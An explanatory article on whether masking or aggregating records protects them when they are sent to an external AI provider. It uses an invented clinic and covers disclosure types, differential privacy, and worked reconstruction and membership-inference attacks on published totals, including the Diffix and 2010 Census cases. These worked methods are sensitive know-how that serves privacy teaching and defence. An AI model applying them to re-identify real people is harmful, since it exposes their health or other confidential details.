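# Is aggregating or masking records enough to protect them when they are sent to an external AI model?

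## What is sent, who can see it, and what counts as disclosure

Many organisations that hold sensitive records, such as hospitals, banks and public agencies, want to analyse them with artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most don't run the strongest models on their own computers and instead send the data to an *external model*, an AI model run by another organisation, the *provider*. The provider receives whatever they send. According to *Ask in the Crowd* (2026), using a hosted model means sending prompts (the text a user gives the model) word for word to the provider's servers, which may log them.

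Organisations commonly start with one of two precautions. Some apply *masking*, which means removing, replacing or altering parts of each record, for instance by deleting names or disguising figures. Others send only *aggregates*, which are figures or descriptions computed from many records, such as counts, averages or a summary of a group. Both precautions predate external AI models. Statistical agencies have worked for about four decades on releasing data without exposing the people in it, according to *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance for the US standards institute NIST. The guidance also reports that since the mid-1990s researchers have repeatedly put names back on records that a publisher thought it had made safe. Whether the same precautions work for data sent to an AI provider depends on what the organisation sends and who can see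 it afterwards.

### A clinic and its records

An invented clinic with 4,000 patients wants an external model to work out why some of them miss follow-up appointments. For each patient, the clinic holds a name, patient number, date of birth, sex, postcode, smoking status, diagnoses, a list of kept and missed visits, and the doctors' free-text notes. One patient, Ruth Odell, is 74 and smokes, and one of her notes mentions that she keeps bees.

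Her name and patient number are *direct identifiers* because each identifies her on its own. Her birth date, sex and postcode are *quasi-identifiers*, values that do not identify a person alone but may do so in combination. The bees are probably quasi-identifiers too, but someone listing identifying fields is unlikely to think of them. Garfinkel and colleagues treat all information as potentially identifying.

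An attacker can turn a quasi-identifier into a name by using *side information*, which is anything they already know or can look up. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a file of medical test results that omits names and patient numbers but includes the room and time of each test. Anyone who gets a second list with rooms, times and names can join the two. Garfinkel and colleagues advise against using the word "anonymisation" at all because nobody can be sure that no such list exists.

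The clinic could send its data to the external model in four forms. The easiest to send is the **full records**. With these, the model can answer almost any question about missed appointments, including questions about Ruth by name.

With **masked records**, the clinic still sends one row per patient, but changes the rows. It might cut birth dates down to the year, black out names in the notes (*redaction*), and replace "Ruth Odell" with a *pseudonym* such as P-2207, a code that someone holding the key can turn back into her name. Pseudonyms let the model see that the same person missed three visits in a row, but Garfinkel and colleagues warn that they often raise the risk of re-identification by routes other than the key. Careless replacements can also help reveal who someone is, as in their example of replacing "George Washington" with PRESIDENT instead of PATIENT.

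**Tables of totals** leave out the individual rows. For example, the clinic computes the share of missed appointments by age band, sex and smoking status, and sends only those few dozen numbers. Many organisations also set a *minimum group size* and release no aggregate for fewer people than that. The model no longer receives the notes, so it will miss any reason for missed appointments that is recorded only there, such as a changed bus route.

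Finally, the clinic could send files for **fine-tuning**, which is further training of a model on a customer's data. It would prepare a few thousand examples, each pairing a patient's full or masked record with whether the patient came back, and the provider would run the training. Unlike an ordinary prompt, training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. A trained model can sometimes reproduce particular items from its training data, which researchers call *memorisation*. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, think that researchers have worried too much about memorisation of the web text on which companies first train their models. However, they take the risk from fine-tuning seriously, because it uses smaller datasets and passes over them more times.

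### Who could learn something

The provider could see the records, since everything sent passes through its servers, though its staff may not read any of it. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people were reading real prompts from OpenAI's ChatGPT to improve the company's models, and that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), hundreds of outside contractors did this work. The chats were anonymised, but OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive information might remain visible.

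A clinic with a business contract would usually get better terms than someone chatting at home. When Mireshghallah and Li compared policies in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, but exempted enterprise customers, some of whom had agreements that the provider would retain nothing. The Project Lily reports are evidence that human review happens and that masking before review is imperfect, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen to this clinic's data. If a reviewer did open it, full records would show Ruth's name beside her diagnoses, masked records would show P-2207 beside the beekeeping, and the tables would show only the numbers in their cells. The reviewer could read fine-tuning files as easily as any other upload.

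An intruder or a court can obtain whatever data the provider has kept. Mireshghallah and Li classify this as a leak that doesn't directly involve the model, and they list several examples. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories. A breach at the chatbot service OmniGPT the following month exposed more than 34 million user messages.

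Courts can order a provider to hand over its logs. On 5 January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to news organisations and other plaintiffs in a copyright case, a small part of the tens of billions that it retains, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had offered to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. The magistrate judge refused, and the district judge also rejected the argument that production would invade users' privacy, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A log holds the prompt and usually the answer, so an intruder in the clinic's case could see both the rows that the clinic sent and anything the model wrote about Ruth in reply. Intruders and courts can obtain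 these logs only if the provider keeps them.

Other users of a model trained on the clinic's data never see the files, only the model's answers to their own questions. *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, a University of Washington post by Amazon researchers, describes a hospital that lets referring physicians query its diagnostic model over a network. Someone with that access could probe the model to find out whether a given patient's record was in the training data, an attack called *membership inference*. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they trained on. The clinic faces this risk if it fine-tunes a model and shares it, or if the provider trains its general models on customers' prompts.

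Readers of whatever the clinic publishes, such as an annual report with a model-drafted page on missed appointments, see the least, only a few sentences and figures. But there are many of them, and some are Ruth's neighbours, who already know a good deal about her. A draft based on full records might quote a revealing detail from a note. If the draft is based on totals, a persistent reader might try to work back from the published figures to individual records, which is called a *reconstruction attack*.

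A measure that protects against one of these people can therefore be useless against another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the general rule that anyone assessing privacy has to specify where the data sits, because leaks from weights, prompts and logs need different defences. For example, if the provider deletes its logs after a month, someone who breaks in next year won't find the records there, but the deletion does not protect records that were used to fine-tune a model.

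### Three kinds of disclosure

Someone can see some data without learning anything about Ruth. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) distinguishes three things an attacker might achieve.

*Identity disclosure* means linking unnamed data to the person it belongs to. For example, a contractor who grew up in Ruth's town reads the masked row for P-2207, a woman born in 1952 who keeps bees, and realises she is Ruth. If the contractor instead matched the row against a named list, such as an electoral roll, that would be a *linkage attack*. Both cases are identity disclosure, even if the row contains nothing sensitive.

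*Attribute disclosure* means learning a confidential fact about a particular person, such as a diagnosis or an income. It can happen without identifying the person's row. Suppose the clinic coarsens its masked file until every record shares its quasi-identifiers (age band, sex and postcode area) with at least three others. The file then has *k-anonymity* with k = 4, because each record matches at least k−1 others. If Ruth and the three women who match her all have emphysema, a neighbour who knows that Ruth attends the clinic can learn her diagnosis from the file.

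*Membership disclosure* means finding out that a person's record was among the data used. Domingo-Ferrer considers it the weakest of the three, but it can reveal a sensitive fact when that fact is true of everyone in the data. If the clinic fine-tunes a model only on records from its addiction programme, anyone who learns that Ruth's record was in the training files also learns why she goes to the clinic, even though no column says "addiction".

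Domingo-Ferrer also argues that membership claims are easier to deny than the research literature suggests. Unless the training data covers everyone in the relevant population, the record an attacker detects could belong to somebody else of the same age, sex and postcode. That seems right if the attacker knows only such quasi-identifiers. The argument is weaker if the attacker has something distinctive, such as a copy of Ruth's blood results, because hardly anyone else would match.

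### Learning a general fact

Statisticians have an older category, *inferential disclosure*. In the definition Garfinkel and colleagues quote, it occurs when released data make it possible to determine some characteristic of a person more accurately than would otherwise have been possible. Read literally, this definition covers far too much. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a medical study in the early 1950s. The study concludes that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer, knowing that he smokes, raises his premium. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so the harm did not come from the use of his record.

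*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) uses the historical example of the large American cancer study that followed people from the 1950s into the 1970s. The study's findings changed the estimated risk of smokers who had never taken part, even though it held no confidential records about them. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore prefer a narrower definition of disclosure, in which a breach occurs when using a person's own data improves an inference about them.

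Whether a figure discloses someone's record depends on how the figure was produced, and its appearance can mislead. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) gives two school examples. In the first, a staff member publishes a "representative" grade average of 3.5 for the ninth grade. It looks like an aggregate, but if she got it by taking the alphabetically first pupil's average, she has published that pupil's average. In the second, she combines the most common first name, the most common surname, the average age and the average grade into a sentence about a fourteen-year-old called John Smith whose grades average 3.1. A week later, a real John Smith joins the class. The sentence contains his name but discloses nothing about him, because nobody used his record to write it.

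None of this lowers Rick's premium. Fioretto and colleagues treat his complaint as an ethical question about which inferences people should draw and act on, separate from privacy. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* likewise treats whether to publish findings about sensitive groups as a policy question.

For the clinic, the distinction works well as long as groups are large. If the model's output shows that smokers miss twice as many follow-ups as non-smokers, and the clinic has 900 smokers, Ruth's record barely affects the result. A neighbour who guesses from it that Ruth skips appointments is applying a general fact to her. If the figure covers women smokers over 70 in one postcode, and there are only two, it mostly describes Ruth and one other person. *Differential privacy* limits this influence by requiring that any given result be almost equally likely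 whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Calculations usually meet this requirement by adding random noise. A number called the *privacy budget* (ε) sets how much one record may change the odds, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

### Identifiable data and trusted recipients

People who discuss sending records to an external model often confuse the question of whether the data still describes identifiable people with the question of whether the recipient can be trusted with it. Fioretto and colleagues similarly distinguish data privacy, which concerns what someone can infer from released data, from data security, which concerns who gets access to it.

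How much the data reveals is a separate question from how far the clinic trusts the provider. Contracts, encryption and deletion rules bear on trust, while masking, aggregation and differential privacy bear on what the data reveals. If the clinic signs a strict contract with a provider that encrypts everything, retains nothing and lets no employee look, Ruth's full record is still exactly as identifiable as before. If the clinic instead computes totals for large groups, adds well-chosen noise and sends only the results, it may need very little trust in the provider, since it might be willing to publish the same numbers. A provider's good reputation therefore doesn't show that the data is unidentifiable, nor does removing names show that the provider's conduct is irrelevant.

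Differential privacy does not by itself protect data during collection, storage or analysis, and a breach of the raw records nullifies its guarantee, according to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that NIST finalised in March 2025. So it matters who adds the noise. Fioretto and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the central one, a trusted party holds the raw records and adds noise to the results. In the local one, people add noise to their own data before handing it over, which makes the results less accurate. The clinic already holds its patients' records, so it can act as the trusted party and send the provider only noisy totals. If it instead uploaded the full records and asked the model to produce the noisy totals, the noise might protect patients from people who see the totals, but the provider would already have every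 record.

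## How individual records are recovered from totals and averages

The easiest way to get one person's record out of totals is to subtract one total from another. Suppose the clinic tells the external model that the 212 people on its lung patient list have missed 531 appointments. That afternoon Ruth Odell leaves the list, and the clinic sends an update with 211 people and 524 missed appointments, so Ruth missed seven. Both totals cover more than 200 people, so a minimum group size of 10, or even 100, would have let them through. Anyone who sees both can do the subtraction, including the provider if it keeps prompts.

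Sometimes an attacker who already knows one person's record needs only one released figure to recover another's. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, give the example of a block with two residents whose average age is 35. Either resident can subtract their own age from the total of 70 to get their neighbour's.

### Three patients and three averages

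With a few overlapping groups, subtraction can recover a whole table. Take a tiny clinic with three patients, of whom two are women and two have diabetes. It releases three averages:

- The mean age of all three patients is 44.
- The mean age of the two women is 51.
- The mean age of the two diabetics is 57.

No average covers fewer than two people. An outsider can still work out every record:

1. The three ages add up to 3 × 44 = 132.
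2. The women's ages add up to 2 × 51 = 102, so the man is 132 − 102 = 30.
3. The diabetics' ages add up to 2 × 57 = 114, so the patient without diabetes is 132 − 114 = 18.
4. The man is 30 and the patient without diabetes is 18, so they are different people. The man therefore has diabetes, and the 18-year-old is a woman.
5. The other woman must have diabetes, and she is 102 − 18 = 84.

The clinic's three patients are a diabetic man of 30, a diabetic woman of 84 and a non-diabetic woman of 18. The clinic never released a figure that linked sex to diabetes, but the outsider worked out the link in step 4 from two ages that didn't match. Anyone who knows the clinic's only male patient can now tell that he is diabetic.

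### Equations and unknowns

The same method works for any number of people. Each person's age is an unknown, and each average, multiplied by the size of its group, gives an equation. Three unknowns need three independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others. The men's total would have added nothing, since it follows from the overall total and the women's. For 4,000 patients, an attacker would in general need 4,000 independent equations. A single table by 8 age bands, 2 sexes, 10 postcode areas and 25 diagnoses already has 4,000 cells.

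An attacker often needs fewer statistics than there are unknowns, because real attributes can take only certain values. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale consider three men whose ages are whole numbers up to 125, which gives 317,750 possible combinations. Once the attacker knows that the median age is 30 and the mean is 44, only 30 combinations remain.

Released figures are often inexact, through rounding or deliberate noise, so the equations hold only approximately. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes the general approach, which is to write the release as a system of approximate linear equations and solve for the hidden values. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out in 2003 how much error is needed to prevent such recovery.

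Dinur and Nissim considered a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether a patient has diabetes. An attacker can choose any subset of the people and ask how many have a 1. The answer may differ from the true count by at most E in either direction. The attacker succeeds by guessing the bit correctly for all but a small fraction of the people. According to Domingo-Ferrer's summary, Dinur and Nissim considered one attacker who can ask exponentially many questions and another who can ask only polynomially many.

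The exponential attacker asks about all 2ⁿ subsets, then picks any list of n bits that agrees with every answer to within E. That list is wrong about at most 4E people. If it wrongly marks k diabetics as healthy, the true count for that group is k and the list's count is 0. The answer the attacker received is within E of both, so k is at most 2E. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E healthy people as diabetic. With 4,000 patients and errors of up to 100, the attacker would get at least 3,600 right. To protect a large share of people, the error has to grow in proportion to n, and counts that inaccurate are close to useless.

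Nobody can ask 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ questions, so this result only shows the limit of what any attacker could do. A realistic attacker is limited to polynomial time and asks about randomly chosen subsets, somewhat more of them than there are people. If the errors are small compared with √n, this attacker can still recover all but a small fraction of the bits. This works because two lists that disagree about many patients will typically give counts around √n apart on a random subset. Errors much smaller than that can't hide the difference, so each question rules out some wrong lists, and eventually only lists close to the truth remain. For 4,000 patients √n is about 63, though the theorem is about growth with n and doesn't give an exact cut-off.

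*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, a post on a website about differential privacy, quotes a standard textbook's lesson that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." A few accurate answers, or many inaccurate ones, may be fine.

### A linear program against a commercial product

An attacker can't test 2ⁿ lists one at a time, and a *linear program* avoids the need to. This is a standard type of problem in which a computer chooses values for many unknowns so as to make some quantity as small as possible, subject to linear constraints. The attack has one unknown, xᵢ, for each person i. For each question q, the attacker has the answer a_q and compares it with the sum of the unknowns for the people in that subset. The computer then solves:

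minimise Σ_q | a_q − Σ_{i in q} xᵢ |, with every xᵢ between 0 and 1.

The attacker finds the values that minimize the total mismatch with the answers, then rounds each xᵢ to 0 or 1 to recover the secret bits. The problem is fast to solve because the unknowns can be fractions until the rounding step.

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) tried to recover individual records through Diffix, Aircloak's commercial system that sat between analysts and a sensitive database. Analysts could ask Diffix as many counting questions as they liked. It suppressed small counts and added random noise to the rest, with more noise for each extra condition in the question. Aircloak ran a public challenge from December 2017 to May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

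The main obstacle was asking about random subsets of clients. Describing one normally takes a long string of conditions, which on Diffix meant a lot of noise. Cohen and Nissim instead multiplied the client number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and selected the clients for whom a certain digit had the right value. This takes very few conditions, and the selected clients are close enough to random.

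The researchers tried to learn which loans had a particular status in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They took a range of client numbers containing 73 loans and asked 3,500 questions, each answered with noise of standard deviation 4. They then repeated the attack on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans. The linear program recovered the status of every loan in all four ranges. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the noise was below the square root of the number of loans in each range (√73 is about 8.5).

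They also simulated the system to see how noise and the number of questions affected the accuracy of the reconstruction. With 100 records and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99% when the noise reached a standard deviation of 5, and below 95% at 7. With the standard deviation held at 4, accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. Each linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

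The attack relied on knowing which client numbers were in the table. But in a further simulation, the same technique tested 100 candidate numbers and found 11 of the 12 that were in the table, with no false positives, so an attacker might not need to know them in advance. Aircloak announced that it had fixed the weakness. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that no longer lets the analyst choose which people go into an answer. That version's documentation still lists a way round this. If a table has an identifying text column of randomly assigned characters, an attacker who already knows that column can again produce random subsets by selecting on pieces of the text.

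An organisation that sends an external model a fixed table is safer than Aircloak was, because the attacker can't pick the questions. Connecting the model to the database and letting it request any counts recreates the setting Dinur and Nissim studied.

### The 2010 US Census

Attackers who can't choose which statistics are published may still be able to recover individual records if the publisher has released a great many. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, identifies only one documented case in which linear reconstruction succeeded against real statistics that a publisher had chosen in advance. The US Census Bureau carried out that attack on its own 2010 census.

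The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. It released individual records for only a 10% sample, with no location more specific than an area of 100,000 people. But its tables covered areas as small as a census block, which can have a single resident. Besides aggregation, the main protection for the tables was *swapping*, in which the Bureau exchanged some households' locations before calculating the totals.

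Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the looser rule for totals was justified. Most of them worked or had worked for the Census Bureau. The final version, published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2025, uses 34 of the 180 sets of tables, or about 5 billion statistics. Every published count is a sum over unknown records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They entered these sums into integer programming software, which solves linear programs whose answers must be whole numbers, and took the first set of records that reproduced every count.

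The record in a one-person block can be recovered without software. For one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table lists a single white resident, another lists that resident as a male aged 25 to 29, and a third lists no Hispanic residents. Larger blocks need the solver, but they can also have only one solution. Abowd and colleagues show that only one set of 16 records fits the tables for a block in Jefferson County, Alabama.

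A second program then calculated how far any two solutions could differ for each block. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the difference was zero, so the reconstruction had to be exact. In those blocks it matched the file after swapping, with ages grouped into 38 bands (single years up to 21, then mostly five-year bands). Anyone can run this check on the published tables, so an attacker would know which blocks were reconstructed exactly.

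In the whole reconstruction, 91.9% of records matched people's original answers on all five attributes with age in bands, and 46.6% with exact age. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the figures were 74.0% and 30.0%. Swapping explains the drop, since the swapped file itself matched the original answers for only 74.0% of people in those blocks.

Abowd and colleagues put names to the reconstructed records by matching them to commercial marketing databases from around 2010 on block, sex and age. They linked 166.1 million people (57.9% of those in the commercial file) to a reconstructed record and got race and ethnicity right for 68.5 million (23.9%). The commercial data was poor and agreed with the census on block, sex and age for only 37.1% of people, so they also simulated an attacker with accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages. This attacker linked 97.0% of people and inferred race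 and ethnicity correctly for 75.5%.

### Whether guessing does as well

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected to an earlier account of this work, in which the Bureau reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on the same block. The Bureau had not estimated how many records would match by chance.

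To test how often guesses would match by chance, Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and filled them with random ages and sexes in national proportions. They then drew new random combinations of age and sex, and 52.6% of these matched somebody on the block. Most blocks are fairly uniform in race and ethnicity, so assigning everyone the block's most common value is right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Census Bureau's match rate, without using the detailed tables of age by sex. They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks than in small ones. One would expect this pattern from chance and the opposite from a real reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using the real 2010 data.

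The critics are right about the headline numbers, and Abowd and colleagues' own results confirm it. They compared their attack with two ways of guessing a person's race and ethnicity. One always picks the most common race and ethnicity on the block, and the other picks at random in proportion to the block's mix. The table gives the share of linked people for whom each method was correct. "Unusual residents" are people whose race and ethnicity are not the most common on their block, who are the only person there of their sex and age band, and who live in a block with exactly one possible reconstruction.

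| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | Unusual residents, commercial data | Unusual residents, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common value on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random, in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, always guessing the majority was about as accurate as the reconstruction, and slightly more accurate with commercial data. For unusual residents, guessing the majority was nearly always wrong. The accurate file contained 3.36 million such people. The reconstruction attack linked 2.42 million of them and was correct about 2.30 million, or 19 out of every 20 it linked.

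In a census block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing "white" for everyone is 90% accurate but wrong about the one person whose race wasn't obvious from the neighbours'. If that person had not filled in the census, the tables would show no Asian resident, so an attack that correctly identifies them as Asian must have used that person's own record. That makes it a disclosure, unlike learning a general fact about smokers.

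Ruggles and Van Riper found that in small blocks, random guessing of age and sex was correct only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's match rate was just over 20%. They attributed the Bureau's rate mostly to luck in picking an exact age within a five-year band. That is plausible for exact age, but it doesn't apply to the results for unusual residents, which use banded age.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the census tables and each assigns different identities. This and the Bureau's finding can both be true. If a block has dozens of people whose exact ages could be anywhere within their bands, the number of possible reconstructions is enormous, but they may differ only in the exact ages. The strength of the objection therefore depends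 on how much the reconstructions differ. Abowd and colleagues calculated that, with age in bands, no other reconstruction could differ from theirs on more than 20.1% of records nationally.

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that starts from a random dataset and adjusts it until its statistics come close to the published ones. The researchers run it many times with fresh randomness, then rank each row by how often it appears across the runs. If each run were a fair draw from the datasets that fit the statistics, a row's frequency would show how likely it is to be in the real data. Real runs only approximate that, but rows high in the ranking were in the real data far more often than rows lower down. An attacker can therefore tell which rows are likely to be real even when many datasets fit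 the statistics.

To account for chance, they compared the ranking with rows sampled from the true population of the country, state, county, tract and block. When the attack started from random data, it recovered more correct rows than every baseline except the block-level one. When it started from a baseline's data, it beat that baseline, including at the block level. They ran it on an ordinary desktop computer, using real survey data and synthetic census records that the Bureau had released.

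*An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction of Census* (2023) reports experiments in which the ranking did not help re-identify people or learn confidential attributes. It seems likely that a row that keeps turning up is often one that many people share, such as a white woman in her forties on a mostly white block, so finding it exposes nobody in particular. Dick and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a row is a different problem from naming its owner. Their result is good evidence that real rows can be recovered from totals, but weaker evidence that this harms the people in them.

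The critics also doubt that anyone would try this. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that census answers are not very sensitive and that voter rolls and property records hold much the same information. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using the decennial census to reveal a named person's answers. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an illustration, and that the same method could expose whether someone's child was adopted or whether an older person lives alone. Ruggles and Van Riper's point is much weaker for a clinic, whose tables would hold diagnoses.

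Detailed totals most expose people who differ from everyone around them. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar pattern when they ran fourteen attacks on thirteen kinds of synthetic or de-identified tables. Most of the successful guesses came from general patterns in the population. The remaining individual risk fell mainly on atypical records, though which records were most at risk varied with the method.

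### When reconstruction fails

Reconstruction fails when there are too few statistics for the number of people. The census attack used roughly 16 statistics per person. If the clinic sends the share of missed appointments by six age bands, two sexes and two smoking categories, it sends 24 numbers for 4,000 patients, or one for every 167. A vast number of different patient lists would fit those numbers. Small reductions in detail also make a difference. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of their 34 tables, the number of people whose reconstructed record was provably exact fell from 97.2 million to 82.9 million.

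Large groups help because each person contributes little to the figure and many combinations of members produce the same total, but neither reason always holds. If 200 patients' treatment costs add up to £2.1 million and one of them had a £1.9 million course of gene therapy, the total is mostly that patient's bill. A large group also gives no protection when everyone in it shares the attribute, as with Ruth and the women who matched her, who all had emphysema.

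Multiple possible solutions protect records only where the solutions differ. If exactly eight lists of records fit the tables, an attacker who finds them all can be sure of any record that appears in all eight and can make a good guess at one that appears in seven. Even an attacker who can't reconstruct a single record may still tell that a particular person is in the data.

The attacker also has to know who is in each group. Many published attacks assume that the attacker already has a lot of information. According to *Anonymization*, one well-known family of attacks assumes that the attacker has every person's complete record except for one sensitive attribute. A stranger reading the clinic's tables has nothing like that, but a former receptionist with an old patient list might have much of it.

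### What small-group rules, suppression and rounding stop

A minimum group size stops people from reading a record directly out of a table. Under a minimum of three, the Yankton block's tables would have been blank. But people can still subtract one larger group's total from another's, so agencies also withhold some larger cells to keep anyone from working out the small ones. This is called *complementary suppression*.

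Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale test both measures together on an invented block of seven people, with two races for simplicity. The agency withholds every figure based on one or two people and applies complementary suppression. It publishes this:

| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
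| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |
| Black male, white male, white female, single adults | withheld | withheld | withheld |

Much of the reconstruction can be done by hand with subtraction. The Black residents' ages add up to 194 and the Black females' to 110, so the one Black male is 84. The females' ages add up to 134, so the one white female is 24. The males' ages add up to 132, which leaves 48 for the two white males. The median age of all three males is 30, so one white male is 30 and the other is 18. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale gave the whole table, including marital status, to a general-purpose solver, which found the only possible set of seven records in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop.

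Withholding more data helps, but only gradually. Without the row for Black females, two solutions fit. If the agency drops the female and male rows instead, eight solutions fit, but four of the seven people appear in all eight. Under this rule, a withheld cell also usually reveals that the group has two people or fewer. Checking a long series of releases for safety is impractical too. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale note that auditing queries for dangerous combinations is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of queries grows.

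Abowd and colleagues found that applying the 1980 suppression rules to the 2010 census redistricting tables would have blanked up to 87.7% of the block-level tables, making them useless for drawing voting districts. The rules would still have offered no provable defence because they lacked complementary suppression. Swapping was also a weak defence. Even with half of all households moved to another location, the attack was right about roughly three in four of the unusual residents it linked.

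Rounding loosens each equation but doesn't remove it. Suppose the clinic rounds the counts of missed appointments to the nearest ten, so that 531 and 524 become 530 and 520. Subtracting them now shows only that Ruth missed between 1 and 19 appointments, which probably protects her well enough. If the three-patient clinic rounds its averages to the nearest ten, they become 40, 50 and 60. The women and the diabetics still can't be the same two people, because their averages differ, so the man must have diabetes. Rounding hides the exact ages, but an outsider can still show that the diabetic woman is at least 66 by adding the women's total to the diabetics' total and subtracting the overall total.

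Dinur and Nissim's result applies to rounding when many figures are released, because rounding error has a fixed maximum size. Rounding to the nearest ten is off by at most 5, well under the √n of about 63 for 4,000 patients. A few dozen rounded counts for large groups give an attacker very little information, but several thousand about freely chosen groups could be enough to recover most of the records. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to random noise set by differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied that system to the 2010 data, the attack was right about only 22% of the unusual residents it linked, hardly better than guessing in proportion.

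## How averages reveal that a person is in the data

As with the addiction programme's training files, knowing that someone's record went into a table can reveal a secret about them. Suppose the clinic wants the external model's help with its 100 HIV patients and sends only their averages. Ruth Odell's name and record are not in the file, but anyone who can show that her record went into the averages learns that she has HIV. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, give a drug trial and an abortion clinic's patients as other examples.

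This is membership inference. People mostly discuss it in connection with trained models, but it also works on a list of averages, and sometimes on a single figure. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) points out that membership is trivial to infer from one exact figure if the attacker knows every other record, because the attacker can compute the figure with and without the target and see which result matches. Few attackers know that much. The more worrying case is an attacker who knows nothing about the other 99 patients.

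### Comparing one person with the averages

This attacker has Ruth's own values, the published averages, and the averages for the population the patients come from, such as all adults in the region. For each attribute, the attacker subtracts the population average from Ruth's value, subtracts the population average from the published average, and multiplies the two differences. The attacker then adds up the products:

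T = Σⱼ (yⱼ − μⱼ)(x̄ⱼ − μⱼ)

Here yⱼ is Ruth's value for attribute j, μⱼ is the population average and x̄ⱼ is the published average. With three yes-or-no attributes (1 for yes, 0 for no), the sum might look like this:

| Attribute | Ruth | Population average | Published average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a statin | 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024 |
| Had a flu jab last year | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.60 × −0.03 = 0.018 |
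| Allergic to penicillin | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.10 × 0.02 = −0.002 |

The total is 0.040. A product is positive when the published average has shifted from the population average towards Ruth's value. If she isn't a patient, the positive and negative products should roughly cancel. If she is, her record has pulled every average slightly towards her, so the total tends to be higher. The attacker decides that she is in the data if the total passes a threshold. Three attributes are far too few to tell reliably whether she is.

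### Why a thousand averages are enough

Suppose the clinic publishes averages for 1,000 unrelated attributes, each true of 20% of the population. Even without Ruth, an average over 100 patients will typically differ from 0.20 by about 0.04 by chance. Her record raises the average by only 0.008 if she has the attribute and lowers it by 0.002 if she doesn't, so no single average can reliably show whether she is in the data.

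But her pull is always towards her own values, while chance is as likely to push one way as the other. As the attributes pile up, her pull grows in proportion to their number, d, and the chance variation grows only with √d. Write n for the number of patients and v for the variance of an attribute, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 here:

- If Ruth is in the data, each product is higher by v/n on average, so the total is higher by dv/n, or 1.6.
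- Through chance alone, each product varies by about v/√n, so the total varies by about v√(d/n), or 0.51.
- Dividing one by the other gives √(d/n), which is about 3.2 standard deviations.

The variance cancels out. If some attributes are more common than others, the attacker can divide each product by that attribute's variance and get the same answer. When the two cases are 3.2 standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them would miss about 6% of patients and wrongly flag about 6% of outsiders.

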